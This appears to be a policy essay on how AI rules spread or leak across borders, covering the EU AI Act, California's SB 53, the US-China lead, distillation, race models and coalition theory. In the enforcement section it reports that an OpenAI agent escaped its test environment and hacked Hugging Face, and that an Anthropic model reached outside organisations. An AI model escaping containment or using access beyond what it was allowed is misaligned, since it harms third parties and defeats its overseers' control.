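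Companies will treat Europe separately when rules affect their business model, as Apple and Meta did in 2024. In June, Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that can require large platforms to work with rivals' products. Many of the features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the EU an upcoming model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its dispute at the time was mainly with data-protection authorities over training on users' posts. Neither case shows that the AI Act's safety duties drove a product away.

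USB-C spread because a separate charging port for other markets would have meant different parts, cables and stock. AI features are different because a company can leave them switched off in some countries. When it does this in Europe, users there wait for the features and the product stays the same elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues think such fragmentation is more likely than a Brussels effect for AI in the short to medium term, as governments increasingly treat the technology as a matter of national power.

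### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team to check models from companies with thousands of employees, though it can ask outside experts for help.

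The first test came in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

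OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests went to providers of the world's most advanced models. The AI Office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and about external evaluation and monitoring. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

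The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

This dispute could decide how far the Act reaches beyond Europe. A company develops the same model for European customers and everyone else, so it can't limit laboratory security to the European market. If the Commission can enforce security during testing, its rules will change how American developers work and so protect people in every country. If the research exemption prevents this, the Act will do little about dangers that arise before a model is released.

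### California's route to the frontier

California's frontier-safety law, SB 53, reaches many of the leading AI developers directly because they have their offices there. The state can question a company's managers and take it to court without threatening its access to customers. That access would give California little leverage, since the state has about 39 million people, half a per cent of the world's population, and its customers are a small part of the market for AI.

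SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which could include models that no customer has used.

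Josephson thought this kind of compute threshold was unlikely to spread, but had in mind a rule about product features, which a company could avoid by selling Californians a weaker version. SB 53 instead regulates the developer's conduct. A company cannot publish a framework for Californians alone, and selling them a weaker product would not exempt it from publishing one.

The law's effect on safety could still be modest. Each company writes its own framework, so a careless company can comply by promising little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. California would also have trouble enforcing the law against a Chinese developer with no office or staff in the state.

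A jurisdiction that relies on companies being based there also risks losing them. If California's rules became very costly, developers could move to another state more easily than they could give up the European market. Congress could override the state's law as well. In 2025 it considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, and although that attempt failed, another could succeed.

Other states may copy California, as they did with car emissions. In 1990 Congress raised national emission standards to California's level, and by 1994 twelve eastern states wanted to adopt California's newer, stricter standards. Illinois's SB 315, like California's SB 53, requires AI developers to report incidents. Illinois may have copied the requirement, but legislators worried about the same accidents could easily have arrived at it independently.

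### Few governments have copied the AI Act

Many countries have imitated the GDPR, but few have imitated the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung count six countries that had adopted rules similar to the GDPR by 2022, including Japan and New Zealand. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, found that Peru had passed two laws modelled on the AI Act, while only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in late 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of its provisions.

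South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but is less strict. Developers of "high-impact" systems need no outside audit, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia preferred guidance or existing laws. Norway is adopting the EU's AI Act, but its close economic ties to the EU make it a special case.

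CEPA's survey dates from the AI Act's early days, and more governments may pass similar laws if the rules work well or a serious accident creates demand for a ready-made law. But the AI Act offers other countries no reward comparable to the GDPR's. Countries with data protection similar to the EU's could receive personal data from the EU more easily, so their companies gained from a matching law.

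*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) expects governments to try different approaches to AI and borrow what works, with the EU learning from others as well as teaching them. Governments already had policies on privacy before the internet, but they are still unsure what the main risks of AI are and which rules would reduce them. On this view, the Act may influence other countries even if they don't copy it closely.

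The EU's postponements make the Act harder to copy, because foreign legislators will have no evidence before 2028 of what the high-risk rules cost or whether they prevent harm. The delay may also suggest that the EU doubts its own rules. Crum notes that pressure from the US government and European companies had led the Commission to consider a pause. But the EU did not postpone the duties on the most advanced models, which matter more for catastrophic risks.

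### Do safety methods spread?

A rule can also reduce risk abroad if developers invent a safety test or technique to comply and others then adopt it. So far there is more evidence that such methods spread than that regulation causes them to spread.

The most widely used example began without a legal requirement. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They hoped this would help make AI do what people want. Developers in many countries, including China, now use versions of this method because it also makes chatbots more helpful.

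Developers gain much less from methods that protect outsiders, such as training models to refuse to help with weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and 15 other companies each promised to publish a plan for managing severe risks. China's latest safety framework covers some of the same risks as the EU's code and American companies' frameworks. This shows that ideas about risk spread between countries, but not that Chinese developers run the same tests or act on the results. US government testers found Chinese models easier to misuse.

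Tests spread more easily than safeguards because a tester doesn't always need the developer's cooperation. Anthropic, for example, tested the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 during the dispute over Fable 5, and anyone can test an open-weight model. A government can therefore discover that a foreign model is dangerous even if the developer never adopted the test, but it can't make the developer fix it.

European customers may have more influence. A hospital or bank that builds a product on a general-purpose model needs documentation to meet its own obligations, and the AI Act lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office if the provider's documents are inadequate. A foreign developer that wants to sell to these customers has a commercial reason to run the tests and write up the results. Developers who ignore the European market or give their models away have no such reason.

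Outsiders also have to know about a method before they can adopt it. Under the EU's code, companies send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office, and much of that material stays confidential. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so a developer in Beijing or Seoul can read them. But companies may leave out trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken security, and another developer may need that information to copy a safeguard.

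## What a slowdown by the leading country does to its rivals

Developers learn how to make AI more capable in some of the same ways they learn safety methods, such as reading what others publish and studying their products. An American slowdown would therefore hold Chinese developers back too if they depend heavily on American work, but would help them overtake American developers if they don't.

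### Two predictions

President Trump wants to protect the American lead and expects China to keep going, so he sees a slowdown as giving up an advantage. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he allowed that "we can put guardrails", but accused "negative forces" of raising dangers that he said would not happen. According to Garekar, he also called the warnings a hoax and wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

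David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission, but he objects to making everyone else ask for approval. He suspects Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from newer rivals. He also points out that any company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims for compensation. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his position as product liability instead of an approval regime.

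Sacks can support voluntary slowdowns and still worry about the American lead, because if one company slows down, another American company can move ahead of it. But if all the leading American companies took his advice at the same time, the country would lose as much time as it would under a rule requiring them to slow down.

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously also want the leading country to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that the risk is greatest in a tight race, where each side drops its precautions for fear that the other will win. A country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. If it wastes that lead, the most capable systems may come from developers who are less careful and whom its laws don't cover.

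The opposite prediction is that a slowdown by the leader would also slow its followers. *America First*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, notes that the same people sometimes claim both that China would overtake a slower United States and that Chinese developers progress by copying American models. If the second claim is true, slowing American development might slow development everywhere, without a treaty. This would be negative leakage, since an American rule would also reduce activity in China. The post describes this as speculation.

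### How followers learn from a leader

A follower can learn from the leader in at least five ways, and a slowdown affects each of them differently.

| Channel | What the follower gains | Effect of a slowdown by the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods and results | Fewer new ones to read |
| Distillation | Training data from the leader's models | No better model to learn from |
| Staff who change jobs | Practical knowledge, often unwritten | They still take what they know, but there is less new knowledge to take |
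| Theft | Weights, designs and internal notes | Less to steal, and more time to improve security |
| Proof that something can be done | Confidence to invest in an approach | Fewer demonstrations |

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, described several of these channels in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. According to Toner (2026), an important insight about training may fit in a single sentence, and researchers often take such insights with them when they change employers or countries. The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, which makes them harder, but not impossible, to steal.

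Thieves have already taken other secrets. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had taken large amounts of confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. In April hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

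The effect of showing that something can be done is harder to trace, because a follower may only need to hear that it worked. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Knowing that the approach worked presumably gave DeepSeek a reason to invest in it, though nobody can say how much later R1 would have appeared otherwise.

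Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. *America First* credits Chinese developers with several techniques that American companies now use to design their own models. China would therefore still have new ideas if the United States slowed down.

The effect on rivals also depends on what a rule delays. If it delays only the release of new models, customers abroad have nothing new to distil while the developer's private research continues, which could slow followers and preserve the lead. A rule that makes companies release a model before using it in their own research would have the opposite effect, because it would give followers early access.

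### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation is the channel with the most public evidence. A follower can use the leader's model to write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from existing data, or grade the answers of a model in training. Good grading is valuable for hard problems because it takes a capable model to judge, for example, whether a program still works after someone has rewritten it in another programming language.

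*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, treats the practice as a serious strategic threat. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had over 16 million exchanges with its models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Toner adds that the companies used more than 24,000 accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

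For comparison, CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples in one stage of training R1. If the tokens from Anthropic were split equally, each company would have 8 to 21 times that amount. The companies therefore collected a lot of material, but these figures don't measure how much of it they used or how much it helped.

The think tank mainly argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep using distillation if it didn't help them. It also cites a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and limited measurements by Epoch AI in which distillation improved a model's scores on particular tests.

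Toner agrees that there is strong evidence of distillation, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Other factors are at least as important, including theft, the movement of staff and real innovation by Chinese scientists. Distillation speeds up or replaces only some stages of training, and the developer still needs chips and expertise for the rest.

These positions are compatible, because a practice can be worth millions of dollars to a company without being the main source of its progress. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data. According to CNAS, outsiders have neither the data nor the original model, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

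Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming than on some tests of abstract reasoning. Distillation could explain this if programming skills are easier to extract, but Chinese companies may also have chosen to concentrate on skills that customers pay for. Much of the evidence about the distillation campaigns comes from American companies that want protection from Chinese competitors.

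### How long is the American lead?

Officials and researchers usually express the lead in months. To measure it, a researcher can give American and Chinese models the same tests and count the months between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the "raw capabilities lead" at about four to eight months but gives no method for the estimate.

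Sacks has changed his estimate of the American lead. In June 2025 he said China was "maybe" three to six months behind, CIO Dive reported. The White House later clarified that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. A year later Sacks put it at six to nine months.

| Estimate by | Date | American lead |
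|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | June 2025 | 3–6 months |
| Andrew Lohn | April 2026 | About half a year |
| David Sacks | June 2026 | 6–9 months |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 4–8 months |

The estimates are close, but this may partly be because people repeat figures they have heard. The result also depends on the test, since a Chinese model can be a few months behind in programming and much further behind in abstract reasoning. Tests of released models also miss what companies haven't released. If AI speeds up AI research, a seven-month lead will mean a larger gap in capability than it does now.

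It is also unclear how much power a lead brings. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in the best model would turn into military domination, and why people treat that advantage as decisive when manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent also matter. If a short lead brings little power, a country loses less by giving up part of that lead.

### What safety rules cost

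In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how much safety rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would reduce America's lead over China. He starts with the cost of testing for catastrophic risks. He estimates that two non-profits that ran such tests, METR and Apollo Research, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million.

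Alexander budgets $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and extra complexity would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in total. He adds another 1% for possible later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

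In Alexander's account, the United States had ten times as much compute as China. If rules raise the cost of training by 2%, American companies can afford a model about 10 / 1.02 = 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times. Alexander considers a tenfold advantage worth a lead of one to two years. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2% increase shortens the American lead by three to six days.

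Selling advanced chips to China would matter far more. Alexander cites a projection in which these sales cut the American advantage in new compute to about twofold. By the same conversion, a drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months.

Some rules might even lengthen the leading country's lead. Security measures that stop an AI system from escaping a data centre also help keep spies out. A small accident could cause a panic and lead to much harsher laws, so a rule that causes little delay and prevents such an accident may save time overall.

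This argument works for rules that cost money, but not for rules that limit speed. A company with $50 billion can easily pay for a $25 million test, but it can't pay to shorten a 90-day waiting period. Alexander conceded that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially. People have since proposed such rules. AI Futures Project, for example, suggests letting companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Its proposal would also require them to use 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.

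Alexander also excludes rules on the use of AI. Under Colorado's 2024 law, schools, hospitals and small businesses would have to assess AI tools every year for discrimination. He thinks burdens like this could slow adoption, where he expects China to compete hardest, and he thinks a lead in compute might not make up for the delay.

### A delay of one month or twelve

A simple calculation shows how dependence changes the cost of a delay. Let L be the lead in months, D the delay that a rule imposes on the leader, and k the followers' dependence on the leader, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The followers then lose kD months, so

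new lead = L − D + kD = L − (1 − k)D

Suppose the lead is seven months. The table shows what remains of it.

| Followers' dependence | Lead after a 1-month delay | Lead after a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 6 months | −5 months: the followers are ahead |
| Half (k = 0.5) | 6.5 months | 1 month |
| Complete (k = 1) | 7 months | 7 months |

A one-month delay by the United States has little effect in every case, but the effect of a twelve-month delay depends almost entirely on k, the degree to which Chinese progress depends on American progress. With half dependence, the United States keeps a narrow lead and the world's most advanced systems arrive a year later than they would have. With no dependence, Chinese developers build those systems first, and the systems arrive only seven months later than they would have.

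During a long pause, followers could appear to be overtaking the leader even if they depended on it completely. They would still have seven months of existing American work to absorb, so their test scores would keep rising until they matched those of the best American models, and then level off. Officials who saw the gap close might end the pause early because they believed China was about to take the lead.

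Nobody has measured k, but it can be estimated from AI Futures Project's view that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In the formula, the lead disappears after L / (1 − k) months. If a lead of four to eight months takes 12 months to disappear, k is between about one-third and two-thirds. This range rests on one group's judgement, but it fits Toner's view that copying matters without explaining everything.

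Dependence could also change during a slowdown, because Chinese companies that could no longer learn from new American models would have more reason to invest in their own research and data. This might not matter much over a few months, but over several years it could make k far smaller.

The figures leave out the risk of theft, which could make the leader better off slowing down. AI Futures Project warns that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race to build a superhuman system, China might steal it almost immediately, leaving them almost no lead. If they slowed their research and improved security in the meantime, they might have a larger lead when they built such a system.

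### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects caution. Its model allows any number of teams, but two are enough to show the main result.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of care, s, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of c − s builds the powerful system first. If the winner took care s, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − s. A team values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by its rival at 1 − e, and a catastrophe at 0, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe.

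Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ in capability. The follower can win only by taking less care than the leader's level minus Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is at most s − Δ, where s is the leader's care. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore has a reason to try to win only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ / e

The most care the leader can take without provoking the follower is Δ / e, or 1 if that is smaller.

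| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's care | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a close race makes the leader less careful. This supports the safety argument for protecting the American lead. Like a larger lead, less enmity lets the leader be more careful, because a follower that can tolerate losing to a careful rival won't take large risks to win.

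Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, as can better information about how the teams compare. Teams without that information have less reason to take risks, because they can't tell how much caution they would have to give up to win.

Under the same assumptions, a rule could force the leader to take full care while leaving the follower unregulated. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the follower then wins with care just below 0.7. The chance of catastrophe is about 30%, compared with 40% without the rule, because the follower no longer has to take such large risks to get ahead. With a lead of 0.4, however, the rule raises the chance from 20% to about 40%, because a less careful follower wins instead of a fairly careful leader.

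In the first case, the world becomes safer, but the leading country's expected payoff falls from 0.6 to about 0.35. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a strict unilateral rule, because some care more than others about who wins.

The model assumes a single race in which the first to finish takes everything, and Bauschard's questions apply to that assumption. It also treats each team's capability as fixed, so the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower's progress depended partly on the leader's, a careful leader would lose less of its lead than the model suggests.

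### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for acting now. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Under his proposal, companies would still train models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

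He proposed three steps in September, and said they need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments. Competition law may otherwise forbid some of this cooperation, and Amodei asked Washington for a waiver, according to Stanciuc.
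3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already backed the idea in July, when they signed a letter asking the US government to help create tools to slow frontier AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter called for international coordination on these tools.

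At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for American legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Under the limit on self-improvement, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period.

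In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that a 60–90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are uncertain and come from the group's own forecasting model. If they are right and Chinese developers are half dependent on American work, even a five-month delay would reduce a seven-month lead by only two and a half months.

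Amodei rejects a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep export controls on chips while negotiating with China. Tarun Chhabra, an Anthropic official, had already told senators that chips were the most important factor the United States could control (Chhabra, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

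This combination could be hard to negotiate. China called the September proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Chinese officials may doubt that a country wants joint restraint while it limits their access to chips. In the race model, chip controls increase the lead but may also increase enmity, and these have opposite effects on safety.

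### Objections from both sides

Supporters of the AI race think Amodei would concede too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. This objection is strongest against the second step, because limiting every company in the democratic countries would leave China as the only major competitor free to move at full speed. It is weak against embedded evaluators, because they need not delay a model by much.

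Other critics accept the case for slowing down but don't trust Anthropic to lead it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. When Amodei proposed the slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might gain from a slowdown that preserved its lead. Sacks suspects the same, but concludes that there should be fewer rules. Amodei's later proposals partly answer Karpf, since they would let a government agency block unsafe models.

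Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of staying at the frontier and showing competitors that safer practices are possible. A leading company has more influence over its competitors' practices, but it also pushes them to develop AI faster, as Amodei acknowledges. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for superhuman systems, so he doubts that the influence is worth the extra speed.

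Lifland thinks the proposed delays are much too short. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay in front. This plan depends on knowing how close China is, which is difficult if Chinese companies keep their best models secret.

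Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei is about how long safety research will take. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The United States might gain about a year of that by slowing down alone, if Chinese developers are at least half dependent on American work. Lifland expects the research to take many years, and no current estimate of the American lead is close to that long. If he is right, the United States can get enough time only through an agreement with China.

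## Free-riding, coalitions and trade penalties

If the United States and China agreed to make AI development slower and safer, every other country would benefit, including any that refused to join. A country that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself is free-riding, which many economists consider the main reason climate treaties are weak. They use models to estimate how many countries would join an agreement voluntarily and how much a penalty for staying out could raise that number.

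### Why a voluntary coalition stays small

No court can force a country to stay in a treaty, so the treaty lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) builds two models on this premise, and agreements achieve little in both.

The UN's agriculture agency, FAO, published a worked example with ten identical countries. In simpler units, each country gains 1 from every unit of pollution that any of the ten cuts, and pays q²/2 to cut q units itself. If Q is the total cut, then

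payoff to one country = Q − q²/2

A country acting alone keeps cutting until the next unit would cost it more than the 1 it gains. The next unit costs q, so the country stops at q = 1. All ten countries do the same, so they cut 10 units in total and each country's payoff is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If they cooperated fully, each would count the gain to all ten and cut 10 units. They would cut 100 units in total, and each country's payoff would be 100 − 50 = 50.

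Now suppose only k of the 10 countries form a coalition. Each member counts the gain to all k members, so it cuts k units, while each outsider still cuts 1. The total cut is k² + (10 − k) units.

| Members | Total cut | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
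| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

In a coalition of four, each member gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving. Its own cut would fall from 4 units to 1, saving it 7.5. The other three would each cut one unit less, so total cuts would fall by 6 units, but the country that left would still be 1.5 better off. In a coalition of three, a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so the coalition holds because no member gains by leaving.

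A member of a coalition of k countries gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by leaving, which is positive whenever k is above 3. This gain doesn't depend on the total number of countries, so a stable coalition has at most three members however many countries there are. A coalition of three achieves about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation when there are ten countries, and about 0.1% when there are a hundred.

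The remaining members could deter a country from leaving by threatening to stop cutting emissions altogether. But they would hurt themselves by stopping, and the model allows only threats that members would have an interest in carrying out.

The limit of three depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. With other shapes, the coalition in the FAO example can have anywhere from no members to all ten, though large coalitions form only when cooperation would add little. Barrett (1998) used a different model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* and found that even three countries cannot sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can on others.

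### Why real treaties are larger

Real environmental agreements have 25 members on average, according to the economist Bård Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. One explanation is that they require little. A country has no reason to leave a treaty that requires only the emissions cuts it would have made anyway. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, 35 countries accepted targets that averaged only 5% below their 1990 emissions.

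Harstad offers another explanation, which depends on the fact that climate agreements usually limit emissions but not investment in clean technology. A country that invests heavily can expect the others to ask more of it in the next round of talks, so countries invest little when that round is close. When a country refuses to join, the others prefer to sign a short-term agreement and wait for that country to return. Investment then falls everywhere, which also hurts the country that refused. This threat is credible because the members prefer to wait, and it can hold a much larger coalition together.

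The threat works only if countries expect to negotiate again. A government that thinks the first country to build a superhuman AI system will win everything might not care about later negotiations.

### When one country's effort makes others relax

In the example above, outsiders cut 1 unit whatever the coalition does. The economist Michael Hoel showed in 1991 that outsiders may cut less when another country cuts more. This happens if each extra unit cut brings less benefit as total cuts grow, because cuts elsewhere then give a country less reason to make its own.

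Suppose the gain from one more unit is 2 − Q/10, where Q is the total cut by all countries, instead of always being 1. With ten countries acting alone, each still cuts 1 unit. If one of them raises its cut to 2.9 units, the other nine each lower theirs to 0.9. The first country cuts 1.9 units more and the others cut a combined 0.9 units less, so the leakage rate is about 47% even though no factory moved and no fuel became cheaper.

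Hoel also found that a country that makes a generous commitment before negotiations can weaken its own bargaining position. The final agreement may then leave total emissions higher than if the country had acted selfishly. This is the best theoretical case for holding rules back as a bargaining chip, a strategy that Cass Sunstein considered and thought unlikely to work.

For the danger of a catastrophic AI accident, the effect might go slightly the other way. In the earlier example of ten developers with a 1% yearly risk each, preventing a failure at one developer averts a catastrophe only if none of the other nine fails, which has a probability of about 91%. If three of the nine halve their risk, the probability rises to about 93%, so the remaining developers' precautions become a little more valuable. But this calculation covers only the shared danger. A cautious country may also lose customers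 or a technological lead to the others, which gives them a separate reason to keep developing AI.

### Do countries really free-ride?

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger dispute that free-riding explains climate policy. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they argued that if it did, governments would make their policies depend on what other governments do, and would not act without a treaty that limits free-riding. Their review of climate policies supported neither prediction. They concluded that the main conflict is within each country, between groups that would gain from climate policy and groups that would lose.

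Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of free-riding make neither prediction, so the evidence can't count against those models. The FAO example confirms this. Each country cuts 1 unit without any treaty because that much is in its own interest. Outsiders cut the same amount whether the coalition has two members or nine, so their policies don't depend on what others do.

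But this reply creates a problem for supporters of the free-riding explanation, because if a free-riding country can act alone and ignore what others do, it is hard to distinguish from a country whose policy depends only on domestic politics. In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained that evidence for free-riding was still missing. Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, also questions the common view that countries do less when others do more.

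Another criticism of the models is that they treat countries' interests as fixed, when these change over time. *Catalytic cooperation* argues that enough first movers can gradually create collective action. Solar power fits this description, since subsidies in a few countries made panels cheap enough for others to want them without a treaty.

Governments need treaties and penalties if free-riding is the obstacle, but if the obstacle is domestic, they need to outvote, persuade or compensate the people who would lose, and an agreement with other countries might not help much. So far, the history of AI rules looks more like domestic conflict. The EU, China and California all adopted binding rules without a treaty, and the American dispute divides the White House from several states and AI companies from each other. But these rules may also be like the one unit that each country would choose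 for itself, in which case free-riding would mainly explain why nobody has adopted stricter ones.

### How AI differs from carbon

Far fewer countries matter for frontier AI than for carbon, since almost all the leading developers are in the United States and China. If the model has only two countries, they cooperate fully. Each cuts 2 units and gets a payoff of 2, compared with 1.5 if either leaves. If only three countries matter, a coalition of three also includes everyone. On this count, the theory gives much more reason for hope about AI than about climate.

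A country's own people may also suffer much of the harm that its careless developers cause. For example, a model that escapes its developer's control could damage nearby networks first. Suppose that each of ten countries gains 5 from a unit of its own effort and 1 from a unit of any other country's. Each country acting alone would then make 5 units of effort, but the world would do best if each made 14. Countries would therefore make 36% of the ideal effort, compared with 10% in the original example.

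Private gains from AI, however, discourage restraint. If they only double the cost of restraint, every country makes half the effort, but the coalition can still have up to three members. The coalition is more fragile if restraint by some countries also shifts customers or military power to the others. In the two-country case, a country loses only 0.5 by leaving, so any competitive advantage worth more than that would end the agreement.

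The model also assumes that each country can see what the others do. If one of the two countries secretly made 1 unit of effort while the other kept its promise of 2, the cheat's payoff would be 2.5 instead of 2. Both would be tempted to cheat, and if both did, each would be back to a payoff of 1.5. Other countries can estimate carbon emissions from fuel use and trade records, but they would find it much harder to tell what a data centre is training or how carefully its owner tests the result.

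In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) describe both common and conflicting interests among the great powers. All of them want to avoid a global catastrophe and to stop small groups from using AI to threaten them. But a country might use international inspections to learn a rival's technical secrets, which makes AI harder to govern than aviation, where the great powers largely agree.

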